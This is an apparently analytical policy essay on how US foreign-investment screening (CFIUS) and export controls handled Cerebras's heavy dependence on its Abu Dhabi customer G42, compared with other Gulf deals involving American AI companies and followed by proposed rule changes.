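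| Technical information | Learns how the machines perform and how to run them | Usually sees only financial information |
| Survival | Can remove most of the revenue by not ordering again | Can sell its shares, which takes no cash out of the company |

Cerebras's dealings with its customers illustrate most of this. It began running a cloud for G42, whose prepayment went toward G42's own machines. OpenAI's contract limits what Cerebras may sell to some of OpenAI's competitors, a restriction that an investor with a 2% stake could rarely get.

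The difference is smaller for technical information. Treasury's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, give the example of a fund that buys 5% of a company and will learn when the company finishes a prototype, but receives no technical details. Learning this alone does not make the investment reviewable. A customer planning a data center around the same product would need to know much more, including its size, power use and cooling, but these details would not teach the customer how to design or manufacture the processor.

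A large customer also depends on its supplier. Once G42 had paid $300 million in advance, it needed Cerebras to stay in business long enough to deliver. A buyer that has trained its engineers on one company's machines also cannot switch quickly to another's.

Dependence on a foreign customer can also affect a company's politics, because the company gains when Washington loosens export rules. In October 2025 Feldman said it was "very much in the US interest" to supply American computing infrastructure to the Gulf, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote that Cerebras was hiring engineers in the UAE and planned to build a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi. There is no public evidence that G42 asked for any of this, and Feldman may believe that the sales are good for the United States, but a dominant customer in the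 Gulf gives him much more reason to say so than a small shareholder would.

### Why the law stops at ownership

CFIUS rules do not ignore contracts, which can help give an investor control. The worked examples in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* show that a small stake can be enough when the investor has other rights:

- An investor with 7% of the votes and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control.
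- An investor with 9% and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives also has control.
- An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not, if it has no other special rights.

In the first two examples, the investor has a legal right to make or block the company's decisions. A customer that threatens to buy elsewhere has bargaining power, but the company can still refuse its demands. CFIUS's authority to review foreign control also depends on a merger, acquisition or takeover, according to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). An ordinary purchase of computers is not one of these transactions.

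There are also practical reasons for the line. A share purchase usually has a closing date before which the government can step in, whereas a company may receive new orders every week. If CFIUS forces an investor to sell its shares, the company normally keeps the money it raised and gets a new shareholder. If the government cancels a customer's orders, the company loses the income and may collapse, which is what officials feared the customer could cause.

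Lawmakers also assumed that export controls would cover what customers receive. Those controls cover a machine shipped to Abu Dhabi but not Condor Galaxy, so neither agency had to approve the orders that made Cerebras dependent on G42.

### What Congress left out in 2018

Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in November 2017, mainly out of concern about China. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Hanke 2021), a former Cornyn aide who worked on the drafting described two gaps the bill was meant to close. Chinese companies were getting American know-how through joint ventures abroad, and they were buying minority stakes in young technology companies.

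The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017*, as printed in the Congressional Record, would have let CFIUS review some contracts that involved no investment in the American company. It covered any arrangement through which an American critical-technology company contributed "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreign party, but exempted contributions made through "an ordinary customer relationship."

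This clause probably would not have covered G42's orders. Cerebras sold and operated finished computers, and nothing public suggests it gave G42 their designs. Lawyers could have argued over whether a customer that supplies 87% of revenue, pays $300 million in advance and earns discounts on stock is "ordinary". But CFIUS would still have had to show that Cerebras was contributing intellectual property as well as support.

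To close the second gap, the bill would have covered any investment in a critical-technology company unless it was passive. An investment of any size would not have counted as passive if the investor and the company had a "parallel strategic partnership or other material financial relationship", terms that CFIUS would have defined in regulations. G42 fits this test closely because it was Cerebras's largest customer and its partner in Condor Galaxy. Under almost any reasonable definition of those terms, CFIUS could have reviewed the $335 million purchase even if G42 had given up its vote and received no technical information.

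American companies with large operations in China fought the clause on technology-sharing contracts. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2018) wrote in May 2018 that "months of intense lobbying" had led to the clause's replacement with a plan to update export controls. The Senate Banking Committee's draft substitute, the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), dropped the clause. It kept the partnership test, with the word "material" added, and included a new section on controlling exports of "emerging and foundational technologies".

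In early July 2018, only the House version of the bill would have covered joint ventures, according to *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)*, a Congressional Research Service comparison by Jackson and Cimino-Isaacs (2018). The final law, which President Trump signed on 13 August, extended CFIUS's reach to some minority investments and required the Commerce Department to set up controls on emerging and foundational technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA* (2020). Joint ventures abroad remained under the export-control system.

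The final law also left out the partnership test. Whether a minority investment can be reviewed depends only on the rights that come with it, not on the investor's other business with the company. This rule is clearer for investors, but it also allowed Cerebras and G42 to argue that their deal needed no review.

Hanke also regrets that House negotiators gave Commerce the power to decide which additional technologies were essential to national security. The Senate would have given that power to CFIUS, and he considered Commerce much less worried about technology reaching China. He is not neutral, since he helped write the bill and later advised clients on CFIUS cases. But his account of the bargain matches the bill texts, which show that Congress considered giving CFIUS some power over commercial relationships and deliberately left them to export controls.

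### Other Gulf deals with American AI companies

The smallest of three comparable deals had the harshest result. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a California startup designing chips modeled on the brain. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced the fund to sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The government gave no public reason, but US officials worried at the time that Gulf investors could pass technology to China.

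Unlike G42 at Cerebras, Prosperity7 was not known to be a major customer of Rain. Rain's best-known prospective buyer was OpenAI, which had signed a non-binding letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on its chips, according to Wired. The government could therefore remove the Saudi fund without taking away Rain's sales, whereas removing G42 from Cerebras in 2024 would have been much more damaging.

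Saudi Arabia was mainly a customer of Groq, another American designer of AI chips. Groq announced in February 2025 that the kingdom had committed $1.5 billion to pay for more of its computing systems, in addition to those already running in Dammam, though some news reports called this an investment in the company. The sum was more than half of Groq's $2.8 billion valuation the previous summer.

This was close to G42's position at Cerebras, except that Groq's machines left the United States. Groq rates its chip at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 6,000 (750 × 8), above the 4,800 at which BIS required a license for Saudi Arabia. BIS could therefore refuse the shipments to the Saudi customer in Dammam or attach conditions to them, whereas the US government had no such control over G42's machines in California.

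In the third deal, a foreign investor bought a stake without being a large customer. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX agreed to sell most of its shares in Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, for $884 million. Court filings showed that about $500 million of the shares were going to a company owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investor that also holds part of G42. CNBC reported that the shares carried no voting rights and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. There was no public sign that CFIUS objected to the Emirati purchase.

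The Mubadala company bought more stock in Anthropic than G42 planned to buy in Cerebras, and both deals were for non-voting shares. But Anthropic did not depend on Mubadala for revenue, and the money for the shares went to FTX's creditors, so Mubadala could have sold them the next day without affecting Anthropic's finances.

Because CFIUS works in secret, these cases do not show how it weighs commercial ties. They do suggest that the size of a Gulf partner's role poorly predicts how closely Washington will examine it. A share of a $25 million funding round led to a forced sale, while $1.5 billion of orders mainly raised an export-licensing question.

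### Did Gulf money keep a rival to Nvidia alive?

The best argument against screening foreign customers is that Cerebras might have failed without one. In 2022 it spent $155.4 million on research and development, more than six times its revenue, and its operations used $164.4 million in cash. It cut staff that year and again in early 2023. None of its 2022 revenue came from G42, according to Al Bayan.

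A slow review could have been very costly at that point. CFIUS took about eight months to review G42's share purchase. If the first Condor Galaxy order had waited that long, Cerebras would have spent about $110 million in the meantime at its 2022 rate. The customer might also have switched to Nvidia, and the United States would then have lost a chip designer while still selling to the same foreign buyer.

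At a congressional hearing on 24 February 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department denied that the UAE had gained improper access to technology and said the country had helped revive Cerebras and GlobalFoundries, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a repost of a news report. Democrats had asked about Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Advancing National Security Through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026) lists Helberg as the hearing's witness.

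Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, while G42 owned little of Cerebras and helped it mainly through orders and prepayments. Helberg's example is therefore a better argument for allowing foreign purchases than for allowing foreign ownership.

It also leaves open the question about the cryptocurrency deal, because Emirati money may have influenced officials on other matters even if Emirati orders saved a useful American company.

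Saving a competitor also does not guarantee that it will keep competing. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder and other senior staff, in a deal that CNBC valued at $20 billion. Cerebras has remained independent, so G42's support did benefit competition, though nobody can know whether other investors would have rescued Cerebras if G42 had not.

### Which rules should change?

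#### CFIUS review of contracts

Congress could let CFIUS review large supply contracts directly. A 2018 National Law Review article objected to the contract clause in FIRRMA because it would have duplicated the work of specialists from Defense and other departments, who already examined license applications for exports of controlled technology. That objection is weaker for Condor Galaxy, which needed no export license, but it holds for most sales of controlled hardware abroad.

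It would also be hard to decide which customers count as dominant. Suppose CFIUS reviewed any foreign customer that supplied a quarter of an American chip company's revenue. Cerebras had $24.6 million in revenue in 2022, so an additional order of $8.2 million would have met that threshold. That is three or four CS-2s at about $2.5 million each. Almost any young hardware company would cross the threshold with its first serious foreign order. A high minimum value would spare small companies, but the government could still delay the orders that larger ones depended on.

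Restoring the partnership test would be more practical. CFIUS could then review an investment in a critical-technology company whenever the foreign investor was also a major customer, whether or not the shares came with one of the three rights. But many companies from friendly countries invest in their suppliers, and some startups would lose useful backers if each such deal could take months to review. Treasury could limit the problem by keeping the existing exemptions for investors from certain allied countries and applying the test only to very large customers, which would easily have included G42.

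A foreign customer could avoid this test by buying no shares. CFIUS would still have no authority over the relationship, but the customer would give up any profit from the supplier's growth. G42 would have missed a large profit, given how far Cerebras's shares later rose.

#### Conditions on export licenses

Export licenses let BIS address officials' greatest worry, Chinese access to the machines. It can require a buyer to check its customers or report how it uses the hardware. In a letter to the commerce secretary about the UAE chip deal, the House China Select Committee argued that any agreement "must also preserve U.S. flexibility to revise terms as threats evolve." BIS can tighten the terms of later licenses if a buyer breaks its promises, whereas CFIUS usually gets one chance to set terms before an investment closes.

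But BIS can attach conditions to a license only when someone needs one. Condor Galaxy did not need one, and since July 2026 G42 has not needed one for AI hardware in the UAE. Proposed controls on remote access would address cases like Condor Galaxy. When G42's permission expires in April 2027, BIS could make renewal conditional on the voluntary monitoring system G42 is now testing, which would give Washington a remedy if G42 stopped cooperating.

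License conditions do little to reduce a customer's leverage over its supplier. Even if BIS had required G42 to report every user of its machines, Cerebras would have depended just as much on G42's money.

#### Disclosure of dominant customers

The government could require American makers of controlled AI hardware to report when one foreign customer and its affiliates supply more than a set share of their revenue. Listed companies already have to disclose in their accounts when a single customer reaches 10% of revenue. Cerebras was private, so the public learned the extent of its dependence on G42 only from the 2024 prospectus.

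Companies would reasonably worry that rivals might learn who their customers were, or that a report would lead to an informal ban. The government could keep the reports confidential, as it does CFIUS filings, and let orders proceed without waiting for approval. A harder problem is that officials might collect the reports and do nothing with them. But even an unused report would be only a small burden on the company, and a report showing that one customer made up 80% of sales would give officials reason to ask who was using the machines, or to help the company find other buyers.

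This is the best of the proposals for a customer that buys no shares. It would have alerted the government early to Cerebras's dependence on G42 without delaying the orders that kept the company going.

#### Faster review for trusted investors

President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries if they kept their distance from American adversaries. In May, Treasury announced a pilot program for CFIUS to collect information from such investors before they filed a deal. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote that the UAE had long lobbied for quicker approvals, and that the announcement came less than a week after an Emirati fund's $2 billion deal involving the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

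Supporters of the policy can point to Cerebras, whose offering stalled while CFIUS examined G42, an investor that American agencies had been studying for years. If CFIUS already has an investor's ownership and history on file, it can spend its time on the new deal. But G42 might not have qualified. *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (AGBI, 2025), a Reuters report, called the policy bad news for companies like G42 because it also tightened restrictions on Chinese investment.

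Fast approval also carries a risk unrelated to China. An honest investor that CFIUS knows well can still gain too much power over a particular company. A file on G42's owners, for example, would not have revealed the terms of G42's supply agreement with Cerebras. Treasury could fix this by asking investors in the program which American technology companies they and their affiliates buy from, how much they spend and what they have promised to buy.
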